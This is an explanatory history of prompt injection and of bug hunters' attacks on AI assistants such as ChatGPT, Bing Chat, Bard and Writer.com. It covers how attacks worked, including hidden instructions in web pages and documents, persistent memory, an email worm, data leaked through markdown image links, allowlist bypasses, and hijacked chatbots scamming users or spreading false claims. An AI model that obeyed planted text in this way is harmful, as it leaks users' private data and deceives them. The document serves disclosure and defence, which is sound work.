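# How application security researchers and bug hunters began attacking AI assistants and agents

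## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and how security flaws are reported

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a product that uses a language model to answer users. An agent is an assistant that can also act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or browsing the web. Prompt injection is an attack on assistants and agents in which someone puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if its user or developer had written it.

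In 2023, people trained in website and app security began publishing attacks on AI assistants and agents. Some worked for security firms, and others were bug hunters, who look for flaws in other companies' software and report them, often for a reward. They exploited a weakness specific to language models and used decades-old practices for finding and reporting flaws.

### One stream of text

Suppose a company sells an assistant that can search its customers' email, and a customer asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The company's software joins three pieces of text to make the model's input. The first is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and describes the tools the model may call. The second is the customer's request, and the third is the text of the messages, which strangers wrote. The software converts the combined text into a list of tokens,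 numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model extends the list by repeatedly adding a likely next token. In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, the web developer Simon Willison (2025) observes that any difference between instructions and other text is lost when everything becomes one list of integers.

Developers of current models label each part of the input with role tags, special markers that show where the system prompt, user request, tool output and so on begin and end. They also train the models to give some roles priority over others. A model should use text from a web page as information but not follow instructions in it. But the tags are tokens too, and the ranking is a tendency learned in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

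*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how weak that tendency can be. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with an open model from OpenAI. The probe rated the passages of the model's own reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, so the style of the text mattered far more than the tags.

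A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model's activations, but that information may not drive the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues therefore also compared the probe's readings with the outcomes of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2% among attempts with the least role confusion to 70% among those with the most.

A 2023 course for developers, made in partnership with OpenAI, had advised them to use a simpler defence, putting delimiters around untrusted text. Willison got past the course's example with text that contained no delimiters. He also describes an October 2025 study in which fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adjusting their attacks as they went. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the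 defences, although most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. In the same month OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. One well-known example asks the chatbot to tell a story as a grandmother who used to read out napalm recipes. The user is the attacker, and any harm is in the text the model returns.

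In a typical prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, an attacker emails someone whose assistant handles their inbox, and the message includes a sentence asking for the latest sales figures to be sent to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the model reads that sentence along with everything else, finds the figures and sends them. Researchers call an attack indirect prompt injection when the injected text is in content that the assistant fetches or receives. The theft is data exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls. Hijacking is the broader term for making an agent carry out the attacker's task with the user's permissions, whether or not any data leaves.

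People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) distinguishes them by whether an application combines trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. If it does not, there is no prompt injection. Under this test, the attacker can also be the user, as when somebody types a sentence into a translation app that overrides the developer's prompt. The victim in that case is the developer. The first public demonstrations of prompt injection were of this kind.

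Prompt injection and jailbreaking sometimes overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so a user can sometimes break them by prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. The distinction still matters a good deal to anyone defending a product. A filter trained on jailbreaks may well block the napalm story but let the email about sales figures through, because nothing in the email's wording is objectionable. The email is dangerous because of what the assistant can access. The same trick might do no more than make a translation app with no tools or private data talk like a pirate.

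### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, developers were building products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, by adding a customer's text to the end of their own prompt and sending both to the model. Riley Goodside, who posted his GPT-3 experiments on Twitter, showed that the added text could override the developer's prompt. He prompted the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence included an instruction to ignore the prompt and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

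The next day, 12 September, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security exploit and proposed calling it prompt injection, after SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. If a visitor types a quotation mark and then a command, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the command, which might delete a table of customers. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the username separately so that the database never interprets the username as a command.

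Others had partly anticipated this. In May, a Twitter user had asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible against services that wrapped GPT-3, and made the same comparison. That month the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection". Willison claims only to have named the flaw. Word of it spread quickly, helped by a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released the same week to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got the bot to threaten to overthrow the president.

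Willison at first hoped that the fix for SQL injection would also work for prompt injection, and asked for a version of GPT-3 that took instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model that did this, and that attacks placed in the data still worked. Days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to this one. By April 2023 he had noted that separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

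*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) later measured the problem he had run into, testing nine models of the day. None had a dedicated mechanism for the separation, and putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message did not provide one. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes how the model represents its input. An ordinary model turns a given token into the same internal vector whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE rotates the vectors of everything marked as data, so the two differ from the first layer on. This improved separation scores without special safety training, but a better score is still a weaker assurance than a parameterised query gives, because some cases remain unsolved. Willison holds that a 99% fix is a failing grade in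 application security, since an attacker will look for the other 1%.

Prompt injection was named by analogy with SQL injection, and the analogy may now do some harm. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that experienced web security people hear the word "injection" and assume that a proper fix exists. He argues that a language model does not separate data from instructions, since there is "only ever 'next token'", and that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

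### Older flaws that hunters would reuse

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, occurs when a website displays text from one visitor without neutralising any code inside it. The next visitor's browser then runs that code as though the site had sent it, with access to the visitor's logged-in session. A chatbot can have the same flaw if its web page runs code contained in the model's answers. *Trust No AI* (2024), a catalogue of attacks by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, lists a case in DeepSeek's product that led to the takeover of a user's whole account.

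Request forgery exploits the credentials that software attaches to its requests. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor has an account, and the request appears to come from the visitor. In server-side request forgery, the attacker gets a server to fetch an address that only the server can reach, such as one inside a company's network. Rehberger compares both to injected text that triggers an assistant's tools, because the tool call uses the user's permissions to do what the attacker wants.

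This pattern is called a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority gets to misuse its own. The computer scientist Norm Hardy coined the phrase in 1988 for a compiler, a program that translates source code, which had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission asked it to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. David C considers this the better model of prompt injection, but notes that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". The remaining option is to limit what the model can do. He passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion on X that included Willison: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would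 then have no access to tools that the stranger could not use.

### From report to publication

Bug hunters brought security researchers' established routine for reporting flaws to AI products. The hunter first builds a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. For an assistant, this might be a document that makes the product send a made-up secret from the hunter's own test account to the hunter's own server. The hunter sends the demonstration to the vendor with the steps to reproduce it. In the next stage, called triage, the vendor's staff or a platform acting for the vendor, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, check that the attack works, that nobody has reported it before and that the vendor accepts reports about the affected product.

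Triage also determines how serious the flaw is. Many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which produces a number from 0 to 10 and counts 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 upwards as critical. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether the attacker can attack over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user must do something for the attack to work, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1 of the system, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a victim's private data, with no account and no special conditions, scores 6.5 if the victim has to click on something and 7.5 if not, because the formula multiplies by 0.62 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. A single click can therefore separate medium from high, which is one reason hunters value attacks that need none. The system suits prompt injection less well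 because models vary from one run to the next, and the formula has no figure for an attack that works three times in ten.

A confirmed flaw may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label made up of a year and a serial number that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the scheme with government funding, and large vendors issue identifiers for their own products. The scheme developed around software that customers install and must update. Flaws that vendors fix on their own servers, as they do for many AI assistants, often received no CVE. Microsoft began issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services in 2024.

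If the vendor runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of qualifying flaws, the hunter may also be paid, usually in proportion to the flaw's severity. AI companies differ over whether prompt injection qualifies. Under coordinated disclosure, the hunter tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, because without a deadline the vendor could ignore the report indefinitely. Ninety days is a common deadline, which Google's Project Zero team made familiar.

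Many reports end earlier. A vendor that marks one "informational" accepts the description as accurate but sees no security flaw that calls for action, and seldom pays. "Won't fix" means that the vendor agrees the product behaves as described but will not change it. Both verdicts are common for prompt injection because nobody can patch the model's tendency to follow planted text. A vendor can usually fix the route by which the damage happens, however. Rehberger's catalogue records that Amazon Q for Business, an assistant, could leak data through links in its answers until Amazon stopped rendering them.

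Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the first report of prompt injection, which the company made privately to OpenAI, to 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report and says it stayed confidential until Goodside's posts in September. Preamble published its own account on 22 September. Its *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* explains that GPT-3 had no quick fix, so the flaw was still there when other people found it. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor can repair a flaw while the report is confidential, but OpenAI had no repair available.

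Later reports could stall in the same way even when they concerned a single feature. On 22 June 2023, Rehberger reported to Google that instructions hidden in a document could make the AI feature in Google Docs produce a scam message urging the reader to phone a number. In December 2024, he listed the flaw as unresolved.

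## The 2023 paper on instructions hidden in web pages

The Google Docs flaw that Rehberger reported in June 2023 depended on instructions written by someone other than the user. Four months earlier, six researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, had named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection and worked out how far it might go. *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), posted online on 23 February, tested the attack mainly on an assistant that the researchers had built themselves. The expanded version released in May, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), added attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

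### Who wrote it

Kai Greshake, a student at Saarland University, and his co-author Christoph Endres worked for sequire technology, a local company that sells IT security services. Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz were researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, and Shailesh Mishra was at the university. Koltermann (2023) recounts in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers* that Greshake and Endres approached CISPA in mid-February because they suspected that products built on language models had a security hole. The group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week.

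The mix of backgrounds affected what they looked for. Academic attacks on machine-learning models had typically used optimisation, in which a program searches for an input that makes the model fail. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that prompt injection takes less technical skill and less control over the model, which gives real attackers a practical reason to use it and might have led researchers in the field to overlook it. Much of their vocabulary, such as payloads, command-and-control servers, persistence and worms, comes from the study of malware. According to Endres, the academics evaluated and confirmed Greshake's results and developed them further.

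### An attacker who never talks to the assistant

The paper's threat model describes an attacker who writes instructions into something an assistant is likely to fetch, such as a web page, a social media post or a public code repository. When a user later asks an ordinary question, the assistant's software retrieves the planted text to help answer it, and the model follows the instructions as it writes a reply or calls a tool. Greshake and colleagues call this passive injection. In active injection, the attacker sends the text to a chosen target, for example in an email that a mail assistant will process.

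An online post had already changed a chatbot's behavior by accident. A user had criticized Bing Chat in the post, and when someone asked the chatbot to look that user up, it retrieved the post and its replies turned hostile. The researchers asked what a person could do with the same mechanism on purpose.

In the threat model, the attacker needs no account with the assistant's maker and no access to the model, and might control only a comment on somebody else's website. Victims could include end users, software developers and automated systems that process messages without human supervision. The paper likens giving a model retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger, which security people would take as a serious warning.

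The attack can do harm only if the assistant retrieves the text, the model follows the instructions in it, and the assistant has access to a tool or private data, or has the user's trust. The demonstrations differ in how many of these conditions they tested.

### What ran on the mock-up

The February version used a chat app made with LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools, and text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI. Depending on the demonstration, the app could search, read the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read an address book or send email. The tools all returned content that the researchers had prepared and did not connect to the real internet. Retrieval was therefore certain, and the experiments tested only what the model did next.

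In one demonstration, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born. The app fetched a copy of his Wikipedia article in which the researchers had hidden a comment, invisible to readers, instructing the model to search for a keyword. The app had no check on searches the user had not asked for. The search returned a longer set of instructions, and the model gave Einstein's birth date in a pirate accent. The hidden comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the model's input, or 1.8%, so an attacker could keep the suspicious part of a public page very short.

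In another demonstration, the researchers gave the app a simple memory that lasted between sessions. Planted text made the model save part of the attacker's instructions there. After a reset, the app behaved normally until the researchers asked about the previous conversation. It then read the saved instructions and came under the attacker's control again, because it treated everything in its memory as trustworthy, whatever the source.

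The email demonstration showed a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. A message contained instructions for the assistant to send it to everyone in the user's address book, and the assistant did so without asking for approval. If the recipients also had assistants reading their mail, the message could spread further without anyone opening it.

The researchers had less success getting the model to coax users into giving their real names and then leak the names through its search queries. It often failed to ask, or asked and did not pass the name on. The attack worked only when they made the model repeat the planted command in its own replies, which kept the command in the conversation history. They also had the app fetch new instructions from an attacker's server before each answer, but found this hard to sustain over several exchanges.

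The February version also included a test on one live product that took in planted text by itself: GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. When a doctored file was open in the editor, a comment in it changed Copilot's suggestions in a different file. But the effect depended heavily on context, and planted comments were much less effective inside larger applications.

### What worked on Bing Chat

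Greshake told Vice (*Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*) that the team got access to Bing Chat only after releasing the preprint. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat appeared in a sidebar and, if the user had opted in, could read the page open beside it. The researchers made a page containing instructions in text with a font size of zero. When a user opened the sidebar on that page, the chatbot said in a pirate accent that the regular Bing Chat was offline and that it was filling in. It then tried to learn the user's name.

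In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) show Bing Chat offering the user a link to the attacker's server with the name written into the address, so that a click would send it to the attacker. A variant used an image and needed no click. On the demonstration's web page, Greshake stressed that the user did not have to ask about the site. Bing Chat treated the site's text as instructions, and nothing stopped it from putting what the user had typed into a link to an unknown server.

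The fraud demonstration worked in the same way. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes a page where Greshake hid text that made Bing Chat pose as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and ask for the user's credit card details. The paper also covers spreading malware by having the chatbot steer the user towards a malicious link. One such attack on Bing Chat still worked after the researchers encoded the planted instruction so that a person could not easily read it.

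In the paper's examples of manipulated answers, the attacker tries to influence what the user believes. The researchers planted an instruction never to use *The New York Times* as a source, and Bing Chat then ran its own searches that supported the instruction. In one session it told the user that the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an article about Twitter removing its verification badge, which did not support the claim. A user who checked the citation would have found a real article, which makes this kind of manipulation harder to notice than a clumsy request for a credit card number. Another planted instruction got Bing Chat to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The researchers also considered automated defamation plausible but gave no examples because the subject is sensitive.

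The researchers also tried to make Bing Chat useless. Some planted instructions gave it long background tasks, so it often timed out before answering. Others corrupted its search terms but left them looking normal. Bing Chat then sometimes made up an answer and cited an unrelated search result.

The team demonstrated the persistent memory, the remote control and the worm only in mock-ups, which by May ran on GPT-4. They also tested the two-stage Einstein attack only in a mock-up, because testing it on Bing Chat would have required planting text on a public page for a search engine to index, and they did not want to expose other people to it. For the same reason, they ran the Bing Chat attacks from files on their own computers. They could not test Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins because they had no access to either.

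Tests by other people fill some of these gaps. Before the May version came out, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, put a line of white text on his public biography page asking Bing to include the word "cow". He later got an AI-written biography that said he had unfortunately won no awards for his work with cows. This was a single harmless case, but it used text planted in advance on a public page, as the threat model required. Schneier, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, reproduces the abstract of a later study that sent planted text to Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The study demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on products already in use.

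### Demonstrations without success rates

The paper does not report how often its attacks worked. The team explained in May that the outcome in a live conversation depends on what the user asked first, how the chat develops, and whether the manipulation stays convincing over several replies. A fair test would vary all of these and repeat each attempt many times, which the team left for future work. They did say that the planted instructions were easy to write and often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show this.

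One working demonstration can refute a claim that a product keeps web content separate from instructions, and the demonstrations on Bing Chat in early 2023 did so. The researchers published their prompts so that others could try them. In July 2023, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reported in a warning, *Indirect Prompt Injections*, that it had reproduced some of the known attacks, but it did not list which ones.

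An attacker can often accept a low success rate. If a planted instruction works one time in twenty and 10,000 people open the page with an assistant running, the attacker hijacks 500 conversations without extra work. The February version similarly argued that even an attack with a small chance of success could do significant harm.

Without success rates, though, nobody could use the paper to compare two assistants or check whether a repair worked. If Microsoft changed Bing Chat and the pirate did not appear the next day, the change might have worked, or the attack might have failed by chance. The tests were hard to repeat exactly anyway, because outsiders could not control the settings of a product that Microsoft kept changing. The team also called for user studies on how many people would have typed in a card number, but did none themselves.

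The February version left open whether training models to be helpful and safe would reduce the problem, or whether models that followed instructions better would also follow planted ones better, as the researchers expected. Their later experience is weak evidence for the second possibility. Text-davinci-003 often failed to carry out the name-stealing instructions, while Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, readily carried them out, but the two systems differed in much besides the model.

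### From preprint to Black Hat

Greshake and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning and, in August 2023, at Black Hat USA, a large industry conference on computer security. They published the peer-reviewed paper on 30 November at the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), held in Copenhagen alongside a major academic security conference. ACM (2023), the computing society behind the workshop, lists it as the winner of the best paper award.

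The claims grew stronger for the industry audience. *Not what you've signed up for* concludes that a foolproof defence is hard to imagine at present and that researchers should study possible defences further. The Black Hat slides state that "there can be no mitigation". The paper cites theoretical work on the limits of training, but neither it nor the slides prove that mitigation is impossible. The slides later list extreme caution as an option, though this makes the assistant less useful.

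Bug hunters and academics were by then using each other's results. The Black Hat slides include Rehberger's attacks on a ChatGPT plugin and on Google's Bard chatbot. Rehberger credits the Saarbrücken paper for the threat model in his slides for the HITCON hacker conference, Embrace The Red's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023). In his blog entry *18th August 2023*, Willison (2023) called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen. Greshake went on to find flaws in products. Willison reports that he and the security firm PromptArmor found that Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses, could leak customers' private data when it summarised a web page containing planted instructions.

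### How Microsoft and others responded

The researchers published their preprint before notifying vendors, reversing the usual order of coordinated disclosure. Their Black Hat slides describe the attacks as speculative at that point. They informed OpenAI, Microsoft and the German information security office only after seeing the attacks work on Bing Chat. In the May version of the paper, they called it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was already well known that text could steer a language model. They also expected no clean fix, and argued that publicity would speed up research and warn users. As with Preamble's report on GPT-3, there was little the vendors could have done during a period of secrecy.

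Microsoft told Vice in early March that it was taking appropriate action, that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, and that customers should be careful with personal information. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading pages on GitHub's free hosting service, where the pirate demonstration was. That blocked the published example, but attackers could still use other sites. A month later Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet at this point". He did not comment on whether his team had found any sign of the problem before launching Bing Chat.

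OpenAI did not answer Vice's questions. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI had published a message format with role tags that its developers hoped would help "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. In June it acknowledged open research questions about tool output that instructs a model to do things the user never intended. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users to confirm before an assistant sends an email, posts online or buys something.

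The German office went further in its July warning, calling indirect prompt injection an intrinsic weakness of the technology. It knew of no reliable defence that did not also significantly limit what the product could do. BSI recommended keeping assistants away from untrusted sources, giving them only the tools they need, and having a person approve critical actions. But it warned that a hijacked chatbot might give the user a convincing reason to approve such an action.

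In March 2024, Microsoft announced "prompt shields" for developers who build assistants on its Azure cloud service. According to Fortune (2024), they detect and block suspicious inputs in real time, and Microsoft designed them to counter indirect prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. According to the earlier German warning, such filters can stop known attacks but have difficulty recognising variations.

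## Chat data stolen through images in ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard

The bug hunters of 2023 paid more attention to how stolen data leaves the product than to planted instructions, which Microsoft's prompt shields look for before the model acts on them. The method they reported most often was markdown image exfiltration, in which the assistant writes an image link that contains private data and the user's app leaks the data by loading the image. Greshake's team used it on Bing Chat to pass on a user's name without the user clicking anything. In the spring of 2023, two people working separately found that ChatGPT could leak conversations in the same way.

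### How an image address leaks a conversation

A model adds headings, links and pictures to its answers by writing them in Markdown, a text notation in which asterisks make a word bold and a few punctuation marks around a web address stand for a picture. The chat app converts the Markdown into a web page. If the page includes a picture, the browser fetches it immediately, without the user clicking on anything.

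A web address can carry data as well as point to a place. When a browser loads a picture, it sends the server the picture's full address, including any words added to the end, and the server usually records it in a log. Marketing companies have long used this to learn who opens their emails, by putting a tiny picture in each message with a slightly different address for every recipient.

Suppose Priya asks an assistant to help with the guest list for a surprise party she is planning. Later in the same chat, she asks it to summarise a web page with a cake recipe. The page's owner has hidden a sentence in white text instructing the assistant to end any summary with a picture from his server and to add the topic of the conversation to the picture's address.

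1. The assistant's software fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input. The role tags around the text are the only control here, and they fail, because the model follows the hidden sentence anyway.
2. The model writes the summary and ends it with an image link whose address finishes with "surprise-party-Saturday". No control compares the link with what Priya asked for.
3. The app turns the link into a picture, and Priya's browser requests it from the stranger's server. The app has no rule about where pictures may come from.
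4. The server returns a transparent picture one pixel wide. Its log gains a line with the time, Priya's network address and the words "surprise-party-Saturday".

Priya sees only a recipe summary. In principle, a developer could block the attack at any step before the last. Nobody has a reliable way to stop the model from following the hidden sentence, but ordinary software loads the picture, and a developer can give that software a rule that always holds. So the bug hunters mostly asked vendors to change how their apps handled pictures.

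### Two discoveries in spring 2023

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer at Netograph, found the flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March. He used the clipboard to get planted text into the chat. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, he describes a web page with a script that adds instructions to whatever a visitor copies from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without rereading it, ChatGPT ended its answer with an invisible image whose address contained something from the chat. Samoilenko could also make every later answer in the chat send him the user's latest message.

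Samoilenko acknowledged that ChatGPT's answers varied from one attempt to the next and that his planted text sometimes stopped working. He found previous messages and code fairly easy to extract, but passwords and access keys very difficult. If the site was slow, the user might also notice that the answer had become strange. He called the attack a combination of tricks rather than a vulnerability, and he agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste. He still thought that OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with markdown images. Willison drew attention to the paper on 14 April in a short note under the same title.

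Rehberger found the flaw independently a few days after Samoilenko. By then OpenAI was introducing plugins, which let ChatGPT read web pages and use other services. A plugin could bring an attacker's text into the chat without the user pasting it. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page made ChatGPT summarise the conversation and send the summary to his server, along with a made-up secret he had typed earlier.

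He reported the image flaw to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. OpenAI had no bug bounty when he first made contact, so he corresponded by email. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, he told OpenAI that plugins would let attackers exploit the flaw remotely. OpenAI replied that image rendering was a feature and that it planned no changes. He later described the outcome as "won't fix".

OpenAI's reply, as Rehberger relays it, does not explain the decision further. The decision could be defended on the grounds that pictures in answers are useful, the attack was unreliable, and in Samoilenko's version the victim had to paste a stranger's text. These arguments became weaker as OpenAI gave ChatGPT more ways to take in outside text and access to more private data.

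Rehberger complained mostly about delay. In *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he argues that a fix in April would have been "pretty straight forward and cheap". Plugins had since begun to rely on displaying images, so a fix would break more products the longer OpenAI waited. In September he found a way around the limit on URL length. He had ChatGPT save the whole conversation through a plugin that makes documents or videos, then used the image to send out only the link to the saved copy. According to *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, on the same blog, he sent OpenAI a draft on 23 September and received only an automated response.

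### Bing Chat, Vertex AI and Bard

Microsoft had received the same kind of report on 8 April, a day before OpenAI, and treated it as a security flaw. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* demonstrated the attack in the browser sidebar, which Greshake's team had also attacked. Rehberger put instructions on a web page, and Bing Chat followed them at once but displayed the image only after two more exchanges. The image's address contained an encoded summary of the conversation and a secret from elsewhere on the page. An attacker could also have placed the instructions in a reader's comment or an advertisement, and so stolen other data on the same page.

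On 15 June, 68 days after Rehberger reported the flaw, Microsoft told him that it had fixed it. As far as he could tell, the main change was a Content Security Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser of the sources from which it may load images, scripts and other material. Microsoft's list allowed images from four Bing addresses, so Bing Chat could still display images it had generated. The browser enforces the list whatever the model writes, and Rehberger's earlier attacks stopped working.

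Google moved faster still on Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio, a tool its cloud customers use to try out models. Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 August 2023, and Google accepted it as a security issue 22 minutes later. It paid him a reward and made the studio display links and images as plain text. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* explains that the studio could not yet fetch outside content, so an attacker depended mainly on someone pasting in untrusted text. Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT had the same limitation. Google rated the likelihood low but the impact high, and still thought the flaw worth fixing.

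Bard, Google's chatbot, was harder to attack because Google already had a Content Security Policy. In September 2023 Google gave Bard access to users' emails and documents. Rehberger then tried planting text in a shared Google Doc, an idea he discussed with Greshake and the bug hunter Joseph Thacker. An attacker can share a document with someone who never asked for it, and the planted text takes effect when Bard retrieves the document. Bard wrote the image link, but the browser blocked the image because Rehberger's server was not among those the policy allowed.

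But the list allowed every address under google.com, where anyone can publish small programs through a Google service called Apps Script. Rehberger wrote one that saved whatever it received to his own document, and the browser loaded the "picture" from it. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, he needed ten attempts and had to include worked examples in the planted text before Bard put the data in the right place.

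Rehberger reported the attack on 19 September. A month later he asked about its status because he wanted to present it at a conference, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. The policy had not changed and Bard still showed pictures, so he thought Google was probably filtering data out of the addresses. *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2023), a set of conference slides, listed the flaw as fixed by November in Bing Chat, Bard, Vertex AI, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Azure AI and the chat service Discord, and as "won't fix" in ChatGPT.

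### Writer.com and the question of who is exposed

The Writer.com report by Greshake and PromptArmor shows how a vendor could misjudge the flaw even with a video of it. The researchers uploaded a file of invented customer records, including social security numbers and salaries, then asked the assistant for a report that drew on a web page with instructions in white text. Writer.com displayed a picture whose address contained the contents of the file. Writer.com had a Content Security Policy, but the policy allowed any address on CloudFront, an Amazon service that delivers its customers' web content, where the researchers hosted their picture.

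PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) includes the researchers' correspondence with Writer. They wrote to the company's chief technology officer and security team on 29 November and sent more detail over the following days. On 5 December the company replied, "We do not consider this to be a security issue", and said that real customer accounts could not access any website. If that were true, it would have prevented the attack, which requires getting the attacker's text into the assistant. The researchers replied that paid accounts had the same flaw, and heard nothing more.

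They published on 15 December, 16 days after their first message, rather than waiting the usual 90. Waiting longer would have made little sense because the vendor did not plan a fix. By 19 December, Writer.com no longer displayed markdown images or clickable links.

### Blocking outside images or limiting where they come from

Writer.com and Vertex AI ended up with the simplest fix, which is to show no outside images. This stops attackers from stealing data through images, and Rehberger considered it probably the best option for Vertex AI, which had no need to show outside images. To close the gap fully, vendors also have to stop showing clickable links. A link with private data in its address sends nothing until the user clicks it, but the attacker can label it as a request to log in again. With both restrictions, the assistant can no longer show a useful photograph or take the user to a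 source with one click.

A list of approved domains is less disruptive, and it worked for Bing Chat, but it fails when an attacker can receive data at an approved address. Bard's list could be bypassed through Apps Script, and Writer.com's through CloudFront. In September 2025 the security firm Noma reported that Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build customer service agents, still approved a domain whose registration had lapsed. According to Willison, the researchers registered the domain and received customers' details on it. In January 2026 he described a similar failure at Superhuman, an email app whose list included Google's document service. A Google Form there could record data sent in an image request, and text planted in one email made the app send out the contents of dozens of others. Salesforce and Superhuman fixed their flaws.

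In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell give two reasons for not relying on such lists. They point out that many legitimate websites forward visitors elsewhere, so an approved address can lead to an attacker's server. They also argue that a strict list produces many warnings about harmless sites and trains people to click through them. What happened to OpenAI's own product supports the first reason well.

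### OpenAI's check on each link

ChatGPT's first protection arrived in the same week as Writer.com's. On 12 December 2023 Rehberger published a custom version of ChatGPT called "The Thief", which invited people to play noughts and crosses, asked for their email address and password, and sent both to his server in an image URL. The attack still worked about a week later, when he demonstrated it live on a consenting user, but it had stopped working by the next day.

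Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a new check, which OpenAI internally called url_safe. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website now sent the image's URL to OpenAI's servers and did not load the image if they classified the URL as unsafe. More than eight months had passed since the April report.

The check covered only the website. Each app had to request it, and the iPhone app did not yet do so, so the original attack still worked there. OpenAI did not disclose how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. He could see no reason why "a" passed and "d" did not. With the nine he could still spell out short words, one picture per letter. Willison (2023), under the same title, called the check "half-baked" and wondered why OpenAI had not simply blocked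 external images.

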